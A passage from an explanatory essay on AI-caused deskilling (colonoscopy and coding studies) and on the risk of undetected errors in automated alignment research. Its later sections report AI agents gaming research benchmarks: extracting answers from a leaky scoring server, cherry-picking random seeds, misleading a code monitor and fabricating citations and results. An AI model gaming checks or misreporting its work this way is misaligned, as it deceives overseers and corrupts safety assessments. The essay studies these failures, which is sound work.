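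The detection rate with AI is a further reason to suspect that a change in the patients explains the drop. Across 20 randomised trials, similar tools raised the detection rate by an average of 8 percentage points, yet the Polish endoscopists found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Either they had become worse even with AI's help, or fewer of the later patients had adenomas. Both explanations fit the Polish data, but Budzyń and colleagues favour deskilling. They suggest that deskilling may even have exaggerated AI's benefit in the trials, if the doctors in the comparison groups had also become used to AI.

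The fall was also very uneven. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. These figures imply that the five women accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The centres with the highest initial rates also fell furthest. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since unusually good results over three months are partly luck and tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

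A weaker objection is that other measures in the study did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. This was also a fall of about a fifth, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but these are so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half.

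Even if the AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly think that people who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. An endoscopist who has learned to wait for the AI to mark the screen might search less thoroughly without it, but still be able to search as well as ever. This would be just as bad for that day's patients as a loss of skill, but much easier to reverse.

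The journal later published letters about the study. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the change may be "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as exposing hidden stretches of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when they used AI, as if they were looking for the AI's marks rather than for growths.

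In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study "hypothesis-generating", which is fair, and ask for trials to find out whether the effect is real. They also say the fall happened after AI was withdrawn, which isn't quite right, because the endoscopists were still using it on other days.

### What later studies found

A Norwegian trial did withdraw the AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

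| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Among the experienced endoscopists, three had lower detection rates than at the start and three had higher ones. The plausible effect for this group ranges from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a lasting effect of that size but don't rule out a smaller one.

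The trial has two weaknesses as a test of deskilling. AI didn't help the experienced endoscopists find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool and not used it effectively. Endoscopists who didn't rely on the tool would be unlikely to lose skill because of it. The trial also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which AI helps most with, so it would have missed a decline in the ability to spot them.

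Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if endoscopists search less well without AI during the months when they also use it, but recover once it is gone. A Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at a single hospital for three years. Half of the rooms had AI, so the doctors worked both with and without it throughout, much as in Poland. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who had been best at the start improved. But the doctors could have got better for other reasons over three years, which could hide a modest loss of skill.

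Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that endoscopists in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in patient groups of the same size. They suggest that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. The original team answers in its *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so a tool that mainly helps with small growths is unlikely to have made endoscopists miss them. The team thinks the groups differed in some way that nobody measured. Even if Henry and East are right, the harm they describe happens while the AI is on, so it isn't deskilling.

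One study found a significant fall and two found none. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirming. That result is a reason to test for deskilling, but it doesn't establish that experienced doctors lose skill, let alone that professionals in general do.

These tools also do much less than current AI assistants. A detection tool puts a box on the screen, but the endoscopist still steers the camera and examines the bowel. A developer who hands a whole feature to an agent gets almost no practice, and may work this way every day for years. If lack of practice causes deskilling, developers could lose more skill than these studies could detect.

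### Skills that never form

Before-and-after studies of experts can't detect never-skilling, because a trainee who never learned to do the work has no skill to lose.

Experienced people face the same risk whenever they work on something unfamiliar. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a doctor with decades of practice may still meet a condition they barely know. Programmers are in this position whenever they start using a new library, a package of ready-made code with its own concepts and pitfalls.

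Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment for Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

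The developers who'd had access to AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who hadn't, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be chance. Developers without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Those using AI still saw plenty of working code, so they got some practice at reading it, but they got less practice at working out why code fails, which reviewers also need to do.

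Not everyone who used AI learned less. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
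| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Half of these people scored about as well as the developers without AI, or better. The two with the highest average produced their code almost the same way as the four who delegated everything, but then asked the assistant about it. These groups are very small, though, and people chose how to work, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners, and those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have been struggling from the start. The experiment shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but not that a particular habit protects against it.

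Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would have remembered a month later or learned by using Trio for longer. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as they could, whereas a developer who expects to maintain the code for years has more reason to stop and understand it.

Coding agents may leave people with even less understanding than a chat assistant does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students, mostly postgraduates, build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent built more accurate games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code.

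With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less well. The students then had to add features to their games without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better than those who hadn't, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

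Some evidence points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared six endoscopists after their training, and those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI, and after adjustment for differences between patients, they were about as good without it as they had been at the start. Trainees may learn something from a detection tool because it shows them where to look but leaves them to judge what is there. A tool that writes the whole program gives them less to do. If AI stops junior staff from learning to find errors, the shortage of competent reviewers will appear only years later, in both alignment research and software.

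### Losing the skill of judging AI output

Losing skill can matter even when an AI tool is always available, because people still have to check what it produces. An expert who loses the ability to do the work may also lose the ability to see when the AI has done it badly. Few accountants mind that they've become slow at long division, but they can rely on a calculator without checking it.

How closely the ability to check work is linked to the ability to do it depends on the task. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about university mathematics, argues that delegation can be quite safe where an easy, limited check exists. Where checking is open-ended, it can require nearly as much competence as doing the work, and people may lose that competence by delegating. For example, a test that uploads a malicious zip archive will keep catching missing path checks even if everyone forgets how the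 attack works, but someone has to understand archives well enough to think of new attacks.

In the earlier invented example, reviewers caught 35% of the 14 flawed drafts that experts wrote with an assistant, and 9.1 got through. If the reviewers' skills then declined until they caught only 20%, 11.2 would get through. To bring that back down to 9.1, the assistant would have to improve enough to cut the number of flawed drafts from 14 to about 11.4. AI models have been improving quickly, so this could well happen. It is less likely for flaws that neither raters nor tests notice, because training doesn't reduce them.

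Reviewing AI output is also a form of practice. A developer who reads thousands of lines of AI-written code a week might become better at spotting its typical mistakes than someone who writes everything by hand. But this depends on finding out about the mistakes, because a reviewer who misses a flaw and never hears about it learns nothing, or learns that code like this is fine.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that sustained use of AI agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here measured that decline in experts. The colonoscopy studies tested whether doctors could find growths themselves, not whether they could tell when the AI was wrong. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, which is closer to oversight, but their participants were new to the library and had used the assistant for half an hour. *AI,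 Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three surveys and reports that they became worse at verifying AI answers. However, its figures measure people's confidence in their checking, and confidence has been a poor guide to performance throughout this research.

The closest result comes from work by Rani and colleagues, cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). They found that people who had used AI tools to help them detect misinformation became significantly worse at detecting it once the tools were removed. Judging whether a claim is false is a relevant skill, but it is very different from reviewing a diagnosis or a security-critical program.

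Researchers could measure this effect in experts by testing how well reviewers find planted errors without AI, then repeating the test after they have worked with AI for several months. Similar reviewers who kept working without AI would also be tested both times for comparison. The errors would have to be equally hard to find in both rounds. Companies can't measure the effect from their own review records, because the catch rate can also fall when drafts improve.

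## Why would flawed alignment research be especially hard to catch?

Reviewers get better at spotting flaws when they learn which ones they missed. In alignment research, they might learn this only after a company has deployed an unsafe AI system. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Many AI companies mainly plan to automate it, according to Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025).

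In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith explains why automating this work is appealing. Learning to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely might take a huge amount of difficult work, and human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while humans still do all the safety work, the humans will probably run out of time.

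Bowkis and colleagues describe a version of the plan that proceeds in generations. Developers first build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design safety tests. They also confirm that these agents aren't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The agents then help human researchers study the next, more capable generation and decide whether it is safe. If they judge it safe, it joins the team that studies the generation after that. Early on, humans choose the research questions and weigh the evidence. Later, they act more like a funding body that judges the results of its grants.

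Bowkis and colleagues ask what honest mistakes could do, setting aside the danger that agents might sabotage this research on purpose. An agent could make a mistake that gets past every reviewer, and the company would then deploy an unsafe system believing it was safe. Finding no solution would be less dangerous, because a company that knows it has failed can still delay deployment. The risk also adds up over generations. If each handover from one generation to the next had a 5% chance of going wrong, ten in a row would all go right only about 60% of the time.

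### The argument for undetected errors

The plan depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, a combined estimate, from many pieces of evidence, of whether an AI system is safe to deploy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can't directly measure whether an advanced AI system is safe, so they measure proxies and judge what the results imply.
2. They have to combine many such results into a single assessment.
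3. Human judgement is systematically flawed at both tasks, and AI agents that learn from human judgement inherit the flaws.
4. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes, but a mistake about safety may not surface until the system is already in use.

The paper concludes that an assessment could pass extensive human checks, strongly indicate that a system is safe, and still be catastrophically wrong. The argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no new experiments.

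Researchers need proxies because nobody can safely test an advanced AI by giving it a real chance to do serious harm. They instead test whether it answers questions honestly, experiment on weaker models, or look for signs of deception in its internal activity. Even if a model tells the truth in 99% of honesty tests, someone still has to judge whether it would also tell the truth about something it had a reason to hide, and there is no known answer to check that judgment against.

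The claim that human judgement is systematically flawed has less direct support. Bowkis and colleagues rely mainly on the history of science, including scientists' long-held belief in the aether. Carlsmith adds that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is any good, so some of them must be wrong. But disagreement is a fairly healthy sign, because it means somebody is objecting. If researchers all made the same error, they would agree with each other, so evidence of it would be difficult to find in advance.

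Whether anyone would catch a mistake in time depends on how capable the system is. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because it shows in the models' written reasoning or in obviously deceptive behaviour. Developers can correct such behaviour after release. The argument matters most for a system that could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that experts dispute how large that risk is.

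### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human alignment researchers make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will find AI's mistakes harder to spot.

One reason is that training AI on human approval leaves in place the errors that raters don't notice. Human researchers also learn what pleases reviewers, since their careers depend on it, so AI differs from them in this respect only by degree.

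AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as `scheming_test.py`. The model under test could infer from the file name what the researchers are looking for. A reviewer might never think to check the name, because a human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake. Models can also recognise authorship from subtle clues, so a test's writing style might give it away in ways a human reviewer wouldn't perceive. Reviewers should catch more of these mistakes as they gain experience, at least the kinds that somebody eventually discovers. For example, a team that has seen the file-name mistake can add it to a checklist.

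A more speculative reason is that AI might produce safety arguments that humans can't follow. Such an argument could depend on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. Reviewers couldn't judge the argument, so they would have to decide whether to trust the system that produced it.

The volume of research also makes review harder, because reviewers have to hurry and because they need to know which results depend on one another. The number of pairs of papers that might share a mistake grows from 45 among ten papers to 499,500 among 1,000.

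Finally, AI agents may share more of their mistakes than human researchers do, because many of them have the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), training data and training process. In research on software security, models from six different companies all left the same hole in the server that fetches addresses, so a review by another company's model may be less independent than it seems. But people share blind spots too, as when the professional Java developers all left out the same certificate check. Nobody has measured whether AI agents or human researchers share more of their errors in alignment research.

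### Ten studies with one shared mistake

Shared mistakes can make an assessment badly wrong even if every study in it is correct up to its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave, they may all be misleading.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone studies it. Each study has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. A favourable result is therefore three times as likely from a safe system, so it multiplies the odds of safety by three. Ten independent favourable results give:

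odds of safety = 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is wrong, and that every study would then come out favourable whether or not the system was safe. The chance of seeing ten favourable results becomes:

if the system is safe: 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.414

if the system is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.100

Dividing the first number by the second gives odds of about 4 to 1 that the system is safe, so the chance that it is unsafe is about 1 in 5. Someone who wrongly treated the studies as independent would put that chance at 1 in 59,000.

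Even a small chance of a shared mistake has a large effect:

| Chance that the shared assumption is wrong | Odds that the system is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 347 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 35 to 1 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 4 to 1 | 19% |

Most of the damage comes from the studies sharing the same mistake. If each study instead had an independent 10% chance of failing in this way, ten favourable results would still give odds of about 8,100 to 1.

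More favourable results from the same kind of study would weaken the case that the system is safe. Twenty would give odds of only about 2 to 1 that it is. Sound studies of a safe system should produce an unfavourable result one time in ten, so a long run of favourable results suggests that the method can't produce an unfavourable one. After ten favourable results, the chance that the shared assumption is wrong has risen from 10% to 39%. Nine favourable results and one unfavourable one would give odds of about 2,800 to 1 that the system is safe, because in this example an unfavourable result is possible only if the shared assumption holds.

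Studies that rest on different assumptions help. If five of the ten studies depended on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, ten favourable results would give odds of about 38 to 1.

In real research, nobody knows the 10% figure, and nobody has noticed some of the shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues warn that comparing papers two at a time may not reveal a dependency. For example, someone could toss two fair coins and record how each one landed and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

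Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. An AI agent could reduce the problem by choosing a few key papers for humans to study, but then the assessment would depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

### The argument about slop

Alignment researchers were debating a similar worry before the paper by Bowkis and colleagues appeared. In this debate, slop means AI output that looks like good work but is subtly wrong. Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that disaster is more likely to come from slop than from scheming.

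In Wentworth's scenario, a company builds AI that can greatly accelerate research, and its alignment team asks this AI how to make superintelligence safe. The AI returns a flawed proposal that looks fine. The team can't test it on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and it has only worked with much weaker systems. The team accepts the proposal, the company goes ahead, and they discover the flaw too late or never.

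Some obvious precautions might fail as well. If the team asks the AI to criticise its own proposal, the AI may produce a defence that sounds good but has a fatal loophole, because convincing these particular researchers is easier than solving the problem. A proof that the AI isn't scheming wouldn't show that its proposal is correct, since an honest AI can still be wrong. A test designed to distinguish real solutions from slop might measure something else.

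This is a forecast, and Wentworth gives no data showing that it is the most likely one. He also assumes that superintelligence is extremely dangerous by default. Readers who doubt that will find the scenario less alarming, even if they agree that AI produces slop.

Demski, in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), finds Wentworth's view plausible, partly because of personal experience with AI-written mathematics. When Demski asked for new proofs, the models often returned ones that looked right but assumed the conclusion in one of the steps. Better models wrote more convincing proofs, and their errors took longer to find.

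Those models are long out of date, and AI has since become far better at mathematics. Even at the time, Demski noted that one can ask a model for a proof that a computer can check, and count it as a failure if the model can't provide one. Safety assessments have no such checker. More recently, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that oversell their work, mostly on larger tasks and tasks that a program can't easily check.

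Demski also recalls a developer who tried an AI tool that was supposed to build whole applications. After a few simple examples, the developer said it was like magic, but the excitement was gone a few hours later because the tool worked well mainly on the sort of example people try first. Demski expects later tools to stay impressive for days or weeks, and worries about ones whose failures take months or years to show.

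Demski argues that mistakes about long-term effects survive because those effects are much harder to test than short-term gains in capability. A commenter on Demski's post objects that an AI that produces slop is just an AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for building more powerful AI should fail too, and it would never get as far as superintelligence. Demski answers that developers can quickly test whether a change makes an AI more capable in the short term, and keep only the changes that do.

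The same commenter argues that slop isn't the underlying problem. Building a superintelligence is easier than building an aligned one, partly because developers can use trial and error to make an AI more capable, so they will probably learn to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. If they build it anyway, it hardly matters whether their AI assistants gave them a convincing wrong answer or admitted that they didn't know.

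Demski accepts that this is an important point, and that the case against slop depends partly on how companies would respond to an AI that honestly said "I don't know". A company that would stop is much safer with such an AI, but if a company would go ahead regardless, better research assistants might only bring the danger sooner. The commenter seems right that eliminating slop wouldn't solve alignment, though it would at least let cautious developers know they hadn't solved it.

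Demski wants researchers to work directly on the abilities that would reduce slop, such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge and preferring valid reasoning over reaching a desired answer. The commenter replies that the same abilities would make AI powerful enough to be dangerous. If so, developing them sooner brings the help and the danger forward by the same amount.

### Can developers train AI to be a trustworthy researcher?

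One version of the slop argument, which Clymer calls "garbage-in, garbage-out", is that humans who don't know how to do the research will train AI to repeat their own bad ideas. Clymer thinks they can avoid this by grading how an AI reaches its conclusions instead of whether they agree with those conclusions.

Developers would give agents research questions and score how well the agents respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. They would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. They would also train several agents under slightly different conditions. To decide whether to deploy a model, the company would have these agents do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate the results and give a combined answer.

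Clymer would test the method by withholding training data from after 2020. Developers could then see whether the agents make better forecasts than people and rediscover key results in major fields. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend testing agents on completed research that is too recent for the agents to know about. Such tests are valuable because the answers are known but the agents haven't seen them. However, they can only reward results that a field has already accepted. If alignment researchers all share a mistake, an agent that corrects it will score worse than one that repeats it.

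Commenters on Clymer's post doubt that grading the process avoids slop. An AI can learn to look careful about evidence, and telling real care from a good imitation takes time and expertise. Clymer replies that training would teach the models to look for subtle mistakes, and that they would find them to the extent that humans can identify them. For mistakes that humans can't identify, the plan depends on the models applying good habits learned on questions people can grade to questions people can't.

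Training an AI on a task developers can grade may make it better at a harder task, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't directly measure that improvement if they can't grade the harder task. For example, developers might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI may learn a lot about the tests without learning much about honesty.

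Clymer argues that AI only has to reach better conclusions than the researchers it replaces, who also have biases and sometimes tell others what they want to hear. This is a sensible standard, but it makes shared mistakes easy to overlook. Agents trained under slightly different conditions still share most of their training, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Clymer also accepts that the method fails if the agents start out seriously misaligned or become so later.

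### Experiments are easier to check than concepts

Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that people can check by experiment, which includes much alignment research. If an agent invents a way to detect deception, for example, other researchers can try it on models they have deliberately trained to deceive. They can argue about what the result means, derive new predictions and test those too. People have a good record of evaluating research in physics and biology this way, and Carlsmith expects them to do reasonably well with empirical alignment research.

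People have a much weaker record with what Carlsmith calls conceptual research than with empirical research, because they can judge conceptual ideas only by thinking and arguing about them. His main examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, conceptual research includes identifying dangers that nobody can test for yet, choosing an overall strategy and building the case that a system is safe. An abstract theory can still count as empirical if it makes testable predictions, as relativity did.

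Carlsmith doesn't think developers have to automate empirical and conceptual research at once. They could start with empirical research and use many AI researchers to study how well different checking methods work. Those methods could then help people evaluate conceptual research. The AI would only need to match the best human researchers at first, so reviewers wouldn't yet have to judge work far beyond human ability. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem of checking AI work, because it holds back AI in medicine and business too.

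Human-level work may still need closer inspection when AI produces it. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process behind it. Someone who reads a trusted colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. That evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so the reader may have to rely more on the paper itself.

Bowkis and colleagues think empirical work involves more judgement than this division suggests. An agent that searches for dangerous behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. Even if it makes these choices well, someone must still decide what the results imply about a more capable model in real use.

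Carlsmith agrees that safety cases are partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. But he is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy human-level AI researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. therefore agree that conceptual work is the hardest to check, and differ mainly on how much of it developers would have to entrust to AI. Carlsmith also thinks the plan could fail because AIs scheme, or because companies invest too little time and money in it.

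### How far the comparison with insecure code goes

AI-written alignment research might be wrong in the same way as the archive importer, which passes every test its user thinks of. A safety assessment could report that a model passed 50 tests but leave out a situation nobody had considered. In both cases, the reviewer has to notice that a test is missing.

Both kinds of flaw can also stay harmless for a long time. A bad safety assessment does no damage if the system happens to be safe, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the work was sound.

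Security researchers, however, can attack the actual program as often as they like before anyone uses it. Alignment researchers can test a model in a simulated environment or experiment on a weaker model, but they then have to judge whether the result applies to a stronger system in the real world. Bowkis and colleagues consider that judgement unreliable.

Software has a long record of failures, including the Common Weakness Enumeration. Alignment researchers have no comparably complete list to give an AI agent, because the failures they fear most haven't happened. A developer can also usually patch a vulnerable program after someone reports the flaw, but a sufficiently powerful misaligned system might prevent people from fixing it.

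In other respects, the comparison with code makes alignment research look worse than it should. A single missing check can let an attacker into an otherwise sound program, but a safety assessment can still hold up despite one flawed study if the other evidence rests on different assumptions. The code benchmarks also consist of tasks chosen for being risky, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate how often AI-written alignment research is wrong.

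Most of the experiments with human developers found no clear loss of security when they used AI, so alignment researchers who use it may also do no worse than they would without it. But those developers worked on small tasks and stayed closely involved, while the plan for alignment is for agents to eventually do most of the research.

Some alignment research has also become more clear-cut over time, as software security does whenever someone turns a new attack into a test. Carlsmith notes that ideas about deceptive AI began as theory and became easier to test as AI systems improved. Researchers can check AI's work on those ideas much as they check code, as long as the systems they test resemble the ones they plan to deploy.

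## What errors does AI-assisted research contain today?

AI agents already do some alignment research, so we can compare the theoretical argument about undetected errors with actual work. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The copies far outscored two human researchers, but also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted.

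### Claude agents on a problem with a score

If AI systems become smarter than people, their trainers won't be able to judge everything they do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues imitate this situation with two language models. A small, weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger, stronger model learns from those labels. The problem is to find a training method that makes the strong model perform much better than the weak one.

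In the main task, the models had to decide which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The agents tried to maximise a score called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% closes three-quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75.

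Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents, which shared their code and findings, reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, since they could invent new methods, had far more working time and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. But they would also have the advantage of cheap working time in real use.

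### How the agents cheated

Some of the agents' methods scored well without solving the problem. In a math version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In a version about judging code, agents ran the code against tests and read off the result. They also worked out which AI model had written each piece of code and which models were right more often.

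The scoring server also leaked answers. If an agent changes only one prediction and the score rises, the new prediction must be the correct label. The agents used this method to extract labels for the five examples where their predictions were least certain. In other cases, they trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the result that scored best by chance and used it to train the next model.

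The researchers patched the setup, but the agents found new ways around it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries, though it may have missed some. The usual way to expose a shortcut is to try the method on a different kind of test data, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that shortcuts in the mathematics and coding tasks passed that check too.

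The agents developed their best method on the chat task, but it also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result. These results on new tasks are stronger evidence that the method was genuine. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

A trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, found an improvement of only half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account, it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on a model that large. The researchers suspect that they implemented the weaker method poorly, but they also say that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

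The researchers chose this well-defined task because a computer could score it. They could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking those ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. The researchers expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce ideas that are much harder to verify.

### A larger experiment with closer monitoring

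*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small models. The agents had to describe each method before they saw its results. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or didn't match their descriptions.

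For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the behaviours, from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck.

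The team found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten copied the format of a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the monitor. Some attempts did more than one of these. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these 39 attempts. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that was caught, and the final judge of each suspected case was also Claude Opus 4.8, which may miss the same problems as the agents.

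The winning methods also appear to have had a side effect that the experiment's check missed. The check rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and all the winning methods passed. Yet the models scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The test used just 200 prompts, so it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. Although Chen and colleagues report this in an appendix and say that the check rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss, a reader who saw only that the methods had passed would get too favourable a picture.

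### Papers that AI systems write from start to finish

Automated research systems go further than these agents by choosing a question, running the experiments and writing the paper. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. It started with nine suggested topics but could choose others, and it wrote 13 papers on AI safety and alignment.

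The team recruited experienced volunteers to review the papers and gave them the code, experiment logs and raw results. The volunteers submitted 282 reviews of 140 papers, and most were unfavourable. Only 16 papers had an average score high enough for acceptance at a leading conference, and 14 of those had only one reviewer. On a scale from 1 to 4, the papers averaged 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. Their presentation was somewhat better than their substance, but not good enough to persuade most reviewers to recommend them.

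Reviewers found integrity problems, such as invented citations or results they couldn't verify, in 39 of the 140 papers. They reported these problems in only 47 reviews, so at least 31 of the 39 papers had just one reviewer who reported a problem. Some of those papers had no other reviewer, and in the rest, the other reviewers either missed the problem or disagreed that it was one. The number of flawed papers could therefore be higher than 39, even with the logs available.

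The study has no human-written papers for comparison, and the company that built the system ran the evaluation. About three-quarters of the reviews also involved some help from a language model, mostly with wording and summaries.

Other audits find errors that even a careful reader would struggle to notice from the paper alone. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real results reported in the wrong place. For example, an agent might report 84% accuracy for its new method when that figure came from a different run. Almost all of these errors would pass a check that only looks for the number somewhere in the agent's files.

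AI agents also make things up, though how often depends heavily on the agent. Kimi Code was the worst of the agents tested in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026). In 77% of its papers, the text didn't match the code or results, and 72% had fake references. It sometimes reported comparisons with methods it had never run.

### Hidden flaws in the experiments themselves

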